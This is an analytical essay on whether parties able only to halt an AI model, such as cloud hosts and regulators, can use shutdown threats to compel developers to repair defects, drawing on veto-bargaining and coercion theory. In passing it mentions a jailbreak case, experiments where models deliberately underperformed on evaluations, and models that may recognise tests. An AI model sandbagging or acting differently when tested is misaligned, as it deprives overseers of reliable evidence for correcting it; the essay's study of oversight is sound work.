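# Threats to shut down AI models as a way to make developers fix them

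## What a party that can only halt a model can and cannot do

Many organisations can stop an AI model from running but cannot change it. A company that rents out data centres can disconnect the machines running another company's model, and a government can ban the model's sale. Normally, only the developer, the company that trained the model and holds its internal settings, can change how it behaves. Whether the power to stop a model also gives some power over its repair is a practical question for cloud companies and regulators, since either can tell a developer to fix a defect or lose access.

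Amazon was in this position in June 2026. Anthropic had just released its model Claude Fable 5, and Amazon researchers found a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards, so that it pointed out weaknesses in software and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon could have stopped offering Fable 5 to its cloud customers, but that would not have changed how the model behaved. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the US Treasury Secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), and the government ordered a halt. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

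### Why stopping and repairing take different assets

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer first trains the model to learn patterns from very large amounts of data, which takes the most computing power, and then refines its behaviour in post-training. In both stages, training software repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to examples. Engineers don't write the weights by hand, so they can't fix a fault by correcting a line in a file. Changing what a model does usually means training it further and then testing whether the change has made something else worse. That takes the weights, suitable data, the training software and people who know how this particular model responds.

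Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes much less than training one. According to Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, inference does not need the tight coordination between chips that training does. Anthropic could therefore make good use of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre that had performed poorly for training. A host is a company whose data centres run a developer's model. It supplies chips, electricity and network connections, and can withdraw all of them without knowing anything about the model's weights.

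Developers can also repair a model's safeguards without changing its weights. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that screens the requests a model receives and the answers it gives, and blocks some of them. Anthropic's June repair was a new classifier aimed at one jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and the new one flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A repair to either the model or its safeguards counts as a fix if it removes or reduces a named defect.

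A host may have some ability to change a model's weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, when a developer delivers a model, the Bedrock team copies the software for running and training it into accounts that the developer cannot enter. AWS also makes private copies of models for customers who want to tune them, and offers content filters that customers can set up around a model. So a host may well have the model's files, some means of training the model further, and a way to screen out bad answers on its own platform. But it lacks the developer's data, tests and knowledge of the model, and presumably the developer's permission to retrain it. Its filters protect only its own customers, and the defect remains in every copy that runs elsewhere.

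Halting power is the ability to stop a model from running or reaching users, but not to change it. This definition is approximate for hosts and fits app stores and governments better.

### Who can halt a model, and how far

A halter is any party with halting power. The main kinds differ in how much of a model's use they can reach.

| Halter | What it can switch off | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
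| Cloud host | The copies on its own machines | Copies at other hosts and in the developer's own data centres |
| App store | New downloads and updates of the developer's app | The developer's website, its service for programmers and, usually, apps already on people's phones |
| Market regulator | Sale and use in its own territory | The same model everywhere else |
| National government | Whatever companies under its jurisdiction do with the model, sometimes including service abroad | Copies of the weights beyond its jurisdiction |

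Of the parties that can halt a model, cloud hosts have the widest range of partial restrictions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that hosts could enforce AI rules by restricting a customer's computing power, refusing to run an unlicensed model or disabling a system that breaks the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that several vendors already document ways to throttle, suspend or terminate a model, and that Google has revocation procedures for designated models, including Claude Fable. One host can carry a large part of a developer's business. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to provide Anthropic with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity,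 though Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause. Some other developers run their own data centres, which no outside host can switch off.

A government usually has to order someone else to halt a model, so its power is mainly legal, while a host's is mainly technical. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats legal authority and technical means as separate requirements and finds that one is often present without the other. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly the technical capacity to stop the system for physical harms and for systems that act on their own. The exact percentages depend on how the two models coded the incidents, but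 the split is a reason not to treat halting power as a single thing that a party either has or lacks.

A party that can only halt a model can do little about an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. A host can delete its own copy and a regulator can forbid sales, but copies on private machines will keep working.

Halts also vary in extent. A full halt removes the model for everyone, while a regional block removes it from one country or market, so the developer loses only its business there. A limited restriction can become a full halt in practice. The June order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the closely related Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it would disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

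A milder option is to refuse new versions while the old one stays in service. An app store can reject an update, or a government can persuade a developer to hold back a release, as the US government did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 under what Perez describes as voluntary agreements. This can help when only the new version has the defect, but if the defect is in the version already running, refusing new versions leaves it in place and can block the fix, which is itself a new version.

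### Veto and steering

A veto holder chooses between what someone else offers and nothing. A party that steers chooses the content of the offer.

Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to one type of question. The developer could retrain it over several months, add a narrow classifier that catches the prompts people have reported, or add a broad one that blocks nearly all the dangerous answers along with many harmless ones. A regulator with only a veto cannot choose among these fixes. If it wants the retraining but receives the narrow classifier, it can either accept that or keep the model off the market. It will probably accept if it thinks the narrow classifier is even slightly better than having no model. Political scientists have studied this pattern in formal models of vetoes.

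Work on AI governance draws much the same line between stopping a system and fixing it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites an earlier scholarly definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A party that can only halt a model can terminate action and to some degree constrain it, but cannot initiate a repair. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* proposes an "institutional veto power" for AI researchers, a formal authority to halt later use of their work when a credible risk of weaponisation appears. Researchers with this power could block a military project but would have no say in what the military built instead.

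*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023) sorts the possible responses to a problem found in a released model into five categories. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists them as restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. A host can shut a model down and can roughly restrict who uses it and how often, but removing one dangerous capability while leaving the rest intact is mostly the developer's work. A party that can only halt a model is therefore left with the least precise responses, and shutdown in particular can badly disrupt the services that depend on the model.

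A party that can only halt a model might still get it repaired by making a conditional threat, like "fix this or I will halt the model". The halter then proposes the repair, and the developer must choose between accepting the proposal and having the model halted. If the developer gives in, the halter gets a repair it could not have made itself, and so steers the model indirectly. Correction authority is the ability to get a defect corrected the way one wants, either directly or through someone else. The claim under test is that a party with halting power gains correction authority by making conditional threats.

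How much a threat to halt a model achieves depends in part on what the party demands. If it demands only that one jailbreak be closed, the developer chooses the method and decides whom to inconvenience. Anthropic's new classifier inconvenienced programmers with harmless requests, and a party that wanted to protect them would have had to include that in its demand. It is also hard to tell whether a threat caused a fix, because developers fix many defects for other reasons and may have been planning to fix this one anyway.

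### Four conditions for the threat to work

A threat to halt a model works only if the developer believes it. Carrying out the threat usually also hurts whoever makes it, since a host loses rent and a government may deprive its own agencies of a tool they use. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries a sudden shutdown could kill people or do serious economic harm. They note that companies have readily withdrawn models before, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but worry that companies will become less willing as more products depend on a model. They had developers in mind, but the same reasoning applies to outside parties. The more widely people rely on a model, the more a halt would hurt its developer, but the harder it is to believe that anyone would order one.

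A halt must also cost the developer more than the fix does. Suppose a developer earns 100 a month, 20 of it through one host. If customers who bring in 15 of that 20 would follow the model to another host, a halt costs 5 a month, and a fix that costs 20 is worth making only if the developer expects the halt to last longer than four months. The threat's strength therefore depends largely on the developer's outside option, which is what it can fall back on if the relationship ends. Anthropic's was probably poor in the spring of 2026. It had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an eightyfold rate in the first quarter, Axios reported, and it was badly short of computing power. A host that threatened to leave then would have had considerable leverage, whatever its contract said.

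A party that can only halt a model also has to tell a real fix from a cosmetic one. A classifier that recognises the exact prompts in a complaint will pass a retest with those prompts but may fail on a paraphrase. Heim and colleagues judge that hosts could learn from billing and hardware data whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the work uses. Without access to the customer's code and data, hosts cannot check what went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Billing data also doesn't show whether a fix works. The halting party can send the model its own prompts or find someone better placed to do so; in June the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5. But tests can mislead. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately did badly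 on capability evaluations, while cautioning that such experiments show what is possible and give little evidence of how common it is.

Finally, compliance has to end the threat. A developer that expects a halt whether or not it complies gains nothing by complying, and one that expects a new demand after every fix may prefer to refuse the first. The threat therefore has to include an implied promise that the halter will leave a compliant developer alone. The halter can make that promise concrete by stating beforehand what would satisfy it, or a law can specify this instead. Existing rules offer little help. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies when a halted system may resume, so a developer mostly has to ask the halter which fix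 will bring its model back.

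## Bargaining theory: what a believed threat can obtain

A developer that receives a threat can weigh it with a short calculation. Let V be the income it earns with the halter's consent, W the income it would have left after a halt, and c the cost of the fix. Let p be the developer's own estimate of the probability that a halt will follow a refusal. Complying leaves the developer with V − c. Refusing leaves it with V if the halter backs down and W if it doesn't, which averages out at V − p(V − W). The developer therefore complies when

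c < p(V − W)

or, in words, when the fix costs less than the loss it expects from refusing.

Suppose V is 100, W is 70 and the fix costs 20. A halt would cost the developer 30, so it would make the fix if it were sure the halt was coming. If it puts the chance at one half, its expected loss is 15 and it refuses. It complies only if p exceeds 20/30, or two thirds. Even if it were certain of the halt, it would not make a fix that costs more than 30. These figures assume that complying removes the risk of a halt. If the developer sees a one-in-five chance of a halt even after it complies, p has to exceed about 87% for it to make the same fix.

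The difference V − W is close to an old measure of power. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that the strength of A's power over B is how much B would lose by not complying. He added that a proper measure must also count what A gives up to acquire or use that power.

The cost c is net of anything the developer gains from the fix. If a defect is driving customers away, c may be negative, in which case the developer will repair it without being threatened. Threats matter for repairs that benefit other people more than the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one such situation, in which a single provider sells access to a model to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost when the model gives toxic answers or unqualified advice. The provider gains from a safer model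 only through the access fees it can negotiate, so it doesn't collect the full value of its safety work and may do too little of it. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. The provider presumably has even less reason to act on its own when the harm falls on people who buy nothing from it or the firms.

### Veto bargaining with the developer as proposer

The formula treats the demand as a single fix at a single price. A developer can also offer less than the halter asked for, and the halter must then decide whether to switch the model off over the difference. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied this kind of choice in local public spending, such as school budgets. An official proposes a budget that voters can only approve or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by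 law, such as zero or the previous year's budget. The official wants as much money as possible, so they propose the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget they will approve. In Oregon the fallback depended on what a district had spent in 1916, so two districts whose voters wanted the same schools could end up with different budgets.

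Cameron and McCarty (2004) explain in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* that the same model fits presidential vetoes, treaties and court review of regulations. When a halter threatens a developer, the developer is the proposer and the halter is in the voters' position, with the halt as its fallback.

Suppose a model scores 20 on a safety scale from 0 to 100. The halter would like 80. It is indifferent between 45 and a halt, and would prefer a halt to anything lower. The developer would prefer to change nothing but would go to 75 to avoid a halt. Both sides therefore prefer any level between 45 and 75 to a halt. The developer knows this and offers 45, and the halter accepts.

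The halter does better if it can bind itself in advance to refuse anything under 70, for instance by publishing a rule it cannot easily waive. The developer then chooses 70 over a halt. *Circumventing Formal Structure through Commitment* (Ingberman and Yao, 1991) reaches a similar result for American presidents, who can offset Congress's control over proposals if they can make "clear-cut" commitments. A party that can edit the model doesn't need anyone's agreement, so it takes 80.

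| What the party can do | Safety level it gets |
|---|---|
| Neither halt nor edit the model | 20 |
| Halt the model | 45 |
| Halt the model and bind itself to refuse anything under 70 | 70 |
| Edit the model | 80 |

The halter can get 45 without a reputation for stubbornness, because it prefers a halt to anything less. But if the developer offered 60, the halter would be worse off carrying out its threat than accepting. It can therefore get the additional 25 points, from 45 to 70, only if the developer believes it would carry out the threat anyway.

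To apply the formula to the safety scale, suppose a halt costs the developer 30 and each point of safety costs the same as any other. The developer would move from 20 to 75 at most to avoid a certain halt, so each of those 55 points costs about 0.55. Moving to 45 costs roughly 14, and moving to 70 costs roughly 27. The developer will pay 27 only if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 91%. If it thinks the chance is two thirds, it will go no further than about 57, and anyone who insists on 70 will have to carry out the threat or back down. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, describes the same tension in threats between states, where larger demands bring a greater risk of war.

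Leverage can thus move a model a long way, but how far depends on two numbers, 45 and 75, which reflect how much each side dislikes a halt and not how safe the model ought to be. Suppose the halter still wants 80. If its own staff relied on the model so heavily that they preferred it at 20 to having no model, the developer could keep it running without offering any improvement. If switching it off did the halter so little harm that it found 65 no better than a halt, the developer would offer 65.

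A halter can improve its position by finding a better fallback than a full halt. For example, it might be able to run the model in a restricted mode that it likes as much as an unrestricted model at 60. The developer then has to offer 60, provided it would lose more from the restriction than the roughly 22 it loses by moving from 20 to 60. A milder restriction would fail because the developer would accept it rather than make the fix. Romer and Rosenthal found a similar effect in school budgets, where voters can be better off if the official may levy some tax without their approval, because rejecting the proposal then no longer means having no schools.

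The power to halt an AI model may have a great deal of influence even if it has never been used. Cameron and McCarty point out that when both sides know each other's preferences, the proposer never makes an offer that the other side would veto, so no vetoes occur even though the power to veto changes the outcome. Counting past halts is therefore a poor way to measure what the power to halt has achieved. They also report a proof by David Primo that further rounds of bargaining change nothing under these conditions. A veto only leads to the same choice in the next round, so the proposer has no reason to improve its offer.

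Real developers are less well informed. Suppose a developer thinks the halter may be lenient and accept 45, or strict and refuse anything under 65. If it offers 65, it avoids a halt but loses 45 points through the work it must do. If it offers 45, it loses only 25 points if the halter is lenient, but a strict halter will order a halt, and the developer will lose 55. Offering 65 is better only when the chance of a strict halter exceeds two thirds. Below that, the developer offers 45, and some halts happen because the halter turns out to be strict. A lenient halter has a reason to bluff, because it gets a higher offer if the developer thinks it is strict.

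Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote with no uncertainty, and Rosenthal (2012) says in *The Setter Model* that their model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The same caution applies to the safety scale, because a developer may be able to change its fallback during the talks by signing with another host, and real defects have no agreed score on it.

### The developer's knowledge of the fix

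A halter that demands 70 has to know what 70 would look like in a real AI model. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their economic model, a principal hires an agent to find a project, and each can put effort into learning how the possible projects would turn out. If the principal learns this, she chooses the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves whatever the agent suggests, because a blind choice would probably be worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

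For example, suppose the halter's favourite fix is worth 100 to the halter, and the developer's favourite is worth 50 to the halter on average. The developer finds a workable fix 90% of the time, while the halter works out which fix it wants only 20% of the time. By Aghion and Tirole's formula, the halter can expect 20 from choosing for itself and 36 from approving the developer's choice, or 56 in all before subtracting the effort of its own investigation. Almost two thirds of that comes from fixes the developer picked. If the halter raised its success rate to 60%, its expected benefit would rise to 78, and most of that would come from its own choices.

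A halter starts with less authority than Aghion and Tirole's principal, who can overrule the agent and impose her own choice. Even a halter that knows exactly which fix it wants can only make that fix a condition and hope the threat is strong enough. If the developer fully believes the threat, the halter has something close to formal authority over fixes within the developer's limit. Whether it also has real authority depends on what it knows.

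Aghion and Tirole list several circumstances in which control passes to the subordinate, and most of them apply to regulators and hosts. A superior with too many matters to supervise learns little about each one, and urgent decisions leave no time to investigate. Company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. A regulator or host is in much the same position if it starts testing only after the developer submits a fix, while customers wait for the model to return. Splitting control among several superiors also weakens each of them, so a developer that answers to three agencies may have more freedom than one that answers to a single agency.

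Threats can also reduce what the halter learns. Aghion and Tirole find that when the two sides' interests differ enough, an agent may share less information with a principal who has formal authority, for fear of how she will use it. A developer that expects every defect it reports to bring a demand has a reason to report fewer defects. If their interests are close, a developer that trusts the halter's judgement may instead share more, in the hope of a good decision.

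### Repairs that the halter can and cannot measure

Even a well-informed party that threatens a shutdown must judge compliance by something it can observe, and the developer will focus its work on that. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate the problem with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Supporters of such schemes expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students the answers to statewide tests to improve her rating.

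In their model, an agent divides limited attention among several tasks. Rewarding one task makes the agent work harder at it and draws effort away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the measured one, and sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage.

A conditional threat gives a developer a very strong incentive to do one task. Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers, with six working on the model's general resistance to jailbreaks and four on the prompts that users have reported. A host threatens to halt the model unless it refuses the reported prompts in a retest. The developer moves all ten engineers to those prompts, and the model passes. General resistance, which the host never measured, stops improving or gets worse. The host gets what it demanded, but the model may be less safe than it would have been without the threat.

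Whoever threatens a shutdown can broaden the test by including prompts the developer hasn't seen, but every test leaves something out. If the test covers only dangerous answers, a developer can pass by making the model refuse more harmless requests too, as happened with Anthropic's June classifier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for competing tasks. Firms often restrict outside work when they can't measure how well an employee does the main job. A halter could similarly refuse to carry the developer's new products until it is satisfied with the repair of the old one. The developer's engineers would then have fewer profitable alternatives to the repair, and the halter wouldn't have to write a test for each part of it. But the refusal would also delay new products that may have nothing wrong with them.

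### Defects with no known fix

Some defects have no known fix, so the formula has no value of c for them. Suppose a regulator demands a model that no prompt can ever jailbreak. If the developer doesn't know how to build one, it cannot comply, however much it stands to lose. The developer also won't comply if a fix exists but costs more than V − W, as a fix costing 40 would in the earlier example.

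Many defects lie in between, where more work brings smaller and smaller improvements. Tsoy represents each firm's costs per unit of output as a + b/n^β, where n is the amount of effective safety training data, b sets the cost of imperfect training, and β sets how fast that cost falls as data increases. The constant a includes the safety costs that would remain even with a perfectly trained model. If β is 0.5, halving the part that training can remove takes four times as much data, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original amount. A threat can push a developer to use more data, but no amount of data removes a. Tsoy also finds that a strict minimum standard cuts profits and might cause the provider to leave the market.

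A threat can still have some effect when no fix exists yet. If research would cost 10 and a halt is otherwise certain to cost 30, the developer gains by trying if its chance of success is better than one in three. The developer might also remove the whole capability in which the defect appears, or add a filter that hides the defect from most users. Either may be better than nothing, but neither is the correction the halter asked for.

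The halter also cannot easily tell whether a developer is unable to fix a defect or unwilling to pay for the fix, since both kinds of developer will say that it cannot be done. The halter may believe a developer that is merely unwilling and give up a fix it could have had, or disbelieve one that is truly unable and carry out a halt that could not have produced a repair. The developer's greater knowledge therefore matters even when the halter is deciding whether to make the threat.

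### Demands unrelated to the defect

In the formula, c can stand for the cost of anything the halter might demand, not only a safety fix. The developer has the same reason to comply whether the demand is to close a jailbreak or to lower its prices. Research on economic sanctions also leaves the content of the demand open. *Sanctions* (Eaton and Engers, 1990) analyses a sender that can harm a target at some cost to itself, and applies the same model to debt payments, trade policy, pollution and the protection of intellectual property.

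They find that the threat alone can be enough if the sanctions last only as long as the target refuses to comply. At the extreme, the target concedes until giving any more would be worse than enduring the sanctions. In the running example, that point is 30. A host that has obtained a fix costing 20 could therefore also demand a rent increase worth almost 10, and a developer that was certain of the halt would still agree.

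Unrelated demands also reduce what a developer will spend on the fix. A developer that has given up 15 in higher rent will spend at most another 15 on repairs, which is not enough for a fix costing 20. A host that cares more about revenue than safety may use the defect mainly as an excuse for other demands. If the host also sells its own AI models, it might ask for changes that make the developer's product less attractive. Governments also want other things, such as access to the model for their own agencies or an end to public criticism. An observer who sees only that the developer gave in cannot tell how much of the concession went into safety.

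The developer can make offers of this kind too. In the veto example, the halter would refuse a model at 30, but suppose it cares enough about money to accept 30 plus a payment of 5. Raising the model from 30 to 45 would cost the developer about 8, so it prefers to pay. Both parties are satisfied, but the model's users are left with most of the defect. Romer and Rosenthal's voters couldn't be paid off this way, because the official had only a budget to offer them. A halter can protect itself by naming the defect in public and stating a test for it, since a private payment would then be harder to explain.

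In the published version of *Sanctions*, Eaton and Engers (1992) conclude that what the sender can obtain depends on the two sides' relative toughness, meaning their patience and how much each suffers. Sanctions that do less harm to the target can sometimes achieve more. A limit on new customers might therefore gain a halter more than the threat of a complete shutdown would.

### Whether leverage amounts to correction authority

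People with authority seldom do the work themselves. A hospital director can't perform the surgery, and a regulator that obtained a model's weights would still need engineers who understood the model better than the regulator did. Aghion and Tirole quote Herbert Simon's definition, under which a boss has authority over a worker if the worker lets the boss choose the worker's actions within an "area of acceptance". By that definition, a halter has authority over a developer that believes its threat. The developer's area of acceptance runs up to 75, and a halter that has bound itself chooses 70, which gets it 50 of the 60 points that a party able to edit the model would get. A demand above 75 would fail, just as an employer's order fails when it falls outside the worker's area of acceptance and the worker quits.

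The halter can obtain even more when the developer is unsure what it would accept. Veto models often limit the proposer to a single offer, but *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) examines a proposer that doesn't know which proposals the other side would reject and can offer a menu. Under fairly common assumptions about preferences, the proposer does best by offering the full range of options, and the party with the veto frequently gets exactly what it wants. A developer unsure of a regulator's limits might likewise offer a narrow filter, a broad filter and a retrained model, and let the regulator choose which fix it makes. The result assumes that a veto leaves the old policy in place, so it applies to a halt only by analogy.

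Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, offer a way to test the claim: they measure a party's influence by how much the outcome changes when that party's preferences change. Suppose the halter in the example comes to want 90 instead of 80, and dislikes a halt as much as before. It will still accept a model up to 35 points short of its wish, so it will refuse anything under 55, and the developer will offer 55. The outcome rises by 10 points, as much as the halter's wish did. By this measure, a halter has real influence over the overall level of safety even if it can't bind itself.

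The test has a different result for the kind of fix. If the halter comes to prefer retraining but would still accept a filter, the developer will keep offering whichever is cheaper. To get retraining, the halter must make it a condition and convince the developer that it would switch off a model even if the filter were tolerable. It must do the same for every other feature of the repair it cares about. A party that can edit the model makes these choices itself as they come up. The case against calling leverage "correction authority" rests mainly on this difference, since the developer still makes every decision that the halter hasn't turned into a believable condition.

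The developer can also influence what the halter will accept. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), the proposer can run a test to persuade the party with the veto. When the proposer expects their interests to be far enough apart, it gains by revealing part of the truth, and a test with only two possible results is enough. A developer that picks its own pass-or-fail evaluation could do the same. It can also start with a low offer, since, as *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) notes, a proposer learns from a rejection and may adjust its next proposal.

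Some manipulation can begin before any defect comes to light. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) models a regulator that sets the rules of a market and can ban a limited number of technologies. The power to ban even one can increase manipulation through strategic releases. The paper is about market rules, not repairs, but a developer might similarly launch a risky feature partly to give it up later as a concession.

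Eaton and Engers distinguish between a concession that the target makes once and cannot reverse, such as releasing a hostage, and an ongoing policy that it can change later. A fix is usually an ongoing policy, which gives the developer an advantage over time because it holds the weights. It can weaken a filter that annoys its customers, or train a new version in which the defect returns, so the halter has to maintain both the threat and its testing for as long as it wants the fix to last.

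How much this matters depends on the defect. A host that has the exact prompts for a jailbreak can describe the fix it wants, test for it and notice if the problem returns. If the developer would rather close the jailbreak than accept a halt, the host may do about as well as if it could edit the model itself. A tendency to behave differently under testing is much harder to put into a demand, because the host would be relying on tests that the model may be able to recognise. The host can still refuse to run the model, but it has to take the developer's word for whether a repair has worked. It also matters how much riskier a model at 75 is than one at 80. If the difference is slight, the host loses little by stopping at 75. If anything below 80 leaves a dangerous capability in place, the developer will accept a halt before it makes the model safe, and a host that settles for 70 keeps a dangerous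 model running.

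## Bargaining theory: when a threat to halt is believed

A developer that receives a threat has to estimate p, the chance that a refusal will lead to a halt. The halter's statements are weak evidence, because a halter that intends to back down also has reason to sound firm. The developer can learn more by working out what the halter would gain or lose by carrying out the threat after a refusal. It also matters whether the halter wants the developer to do something or only to refrain from doing something.

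### Why it is harder to make a developer act

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make someone act. A driver who parks across a road deters others from using it, because the next driver has to decide whether to crash. Making the parked driver move is harder. Someone has to drive at them fast enough that only the parked driver can prevent the collision, but slowly enough to leave them time to move.

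A regulator that must approve every model before it goes on sale can find a defect, withhold approval and wait, and the developer earns nothing from the model until it fixes the defect. If a host finds the same defect in a model it already runs and the developer ignores its threat, the host has to disconnect a service that people are using and that earns it rent. A fix may therefore be harder to get a month after release than before it.

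A demand for action also needs a deadline. Schelling points out that it must leave the target enough time to comply, but not so much that the target doesn't need to. Whoever halts the model must also be able to sustain the halt for that long. If customers will tolerate two weeks without the model and retraining takes three months, the threat can only get the developer to do what fits in two weeks, such as adding a filter. Schelling's remedy is to take a pledge or a hostage, which the coercer can use to enforce the slower parts of the demand after the crisis ends. For instance, a developer might give outside testers access to the model until the retraining is done.

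The demand "make it safer" needs more explanation than "don't release this model" because it leaves open how much safer. Someone who threatens a halt without knowing which changes would help may have to demand a result, like a father who tells his son to get better grades. Schelling warns that such results are often slow, uncertain and hard to attribute. A developer might work hard and fail to reduce jailbreaks, or jailbreaks might fall because users lost interest.

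Giving in to a demand for action is also more conspicuous than giving in to a demand to hold off. In 1962 the Soviet Union could not claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. A developer that retrains a model after a public ultimatum shows every other host and government that it yields to threats, whereas one that delays a release can say the model wasn't ready. Schelling saw some merit in vague or private demands because the target can meet them with less embarrassment. But private demands are also easier to settle with a private payment, and keeping a demand vague or private makes compliance harder for anyone to check.

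### What the halter gains from a halt

Once a developer has refused, a host can either carry on or halt the model. Let h be what the host earns from hosting it, d the harm that the host itself bears from the defect, such as complaints and legal claims, and r what it could earn by using the same machines for something else. Carrying on is worth h − d and halting is worth r. In a single round, the host will therefore carry out its threat only if

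r > h − d

If h is $30 million a month and d is $4 million, carrying on is worth $26 million a month. If the host could earn $25 million a month by reusing the capacity, halting would cost it $1 million a month, so the threat is empty and a developer that knows these figures will ignore it. If the host could earn $28 million, it would gain $2 million a month by halting, and the developer should believe the threat.

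Harm to other people affects the calculation only if it also harms the host. A jailbreak could do 50 million dollars of damage a month to strangers and still leave d at 4. A law that made the host pay for a tenth of that damage would raise d to 9, and the threat would be credible even at 25.

The size of the rent matters less than the gap between the rent and what the machines would be worth to their owner after a halt. SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, but disconnecting either of them would cost it little if another developer would take the machines at nearly the same price. Using the machines itself might be worth much less to SpaceX. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, it couldn't make Colossus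 1 work for its own model, Grok.

The same condition applies loosely to governments and app stores. For a government, h is the benefit of having the model available, including to its own agencies, and r is the benefit of the best replacement.

The formula treats a halt as permanent, but a host usually means to switch the model back on once the developer complies. Halting at a loss may then make sense. With r at 25, a one-month halt costs 1, and if it leads to a fix that removes all the harm, the host saves 4 a month from then on. But a host could hardly find a new tenant for one month. If the machines stood idle, the halt would cost 26, and the fix would take six and a half months to make up for it. Each further month of refusal would cost another 26, so a developer that can hold out for a while may expect the host to give up first.

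### Reputation

Someone who can halt many developers' models might halt one at a loss to frighten the other developers. Reinhard Selten (1974) found a problem with this reasoning in *The Chain Store Paradox*. In his game, as Trockel (1986) describes it in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, a chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and a local competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. In each town, the chain earns 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if the competitor enters and the chain shares the market peacefully, and nothing if the competitor enters and the chain starts a price war.

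Fighting the first few competitors would make the chain more money if it scared off the others. By Trockel's figures, a chain that fought seven and thereby kept out the next nine would have earned 45, compared with 40 from sharing the market in all 20 towns. But in the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will share. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town would scare nobody, and the chain will share there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights and all 20 competitors enter. A host that faces 20 developers in turn, and loses money on every halt, has the same problem.

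Selten called this a paradox because people would plausibly play the game differently. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt is enough to change the result. They let the competitors suspect that the chain might prefer a price war. A chain that would rather share then has a reason to fight early on, to maintain that suspicion. In one of their examples, the competitors see a one in ten chance that the chain prefers a price war, and each would gain as much from a peaceful reception as it would lose from a price war. With 20 towns, their formulas imply that the first 17 competitors stay out. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, also found that costly fights with early challengers can pay off by deterring later ones.

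A slight suspicion that a host would be glad to halt a model might therefore make most developers comply, as long as the host gains more from their compliance than it loses from a halt. Developers might suspect this because of the host's principles, or because they believe it has another customer waiting.

Such a reputation is easy to lose. In Kreps and Wilson's game, a chain store that shares its market once can no longer deter other entrants, because only a chain that dislikes fighting would share. A reputation also depends on developers hearing how earlier disputes ended, which private settlements can prevent. Finally, reputation stops working in the last few rounds of the game, and a host with only four or five large AI developers as tenants may always be close to those rounds.

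Developers have reputations to protect as well. Kreps and Wilson also analyse a game in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs, and both may keep fighting at a loss to avoid looking weak. A developer that sells in many countries might refuse to make a cheap fix for one government because other governments would then make demands too.

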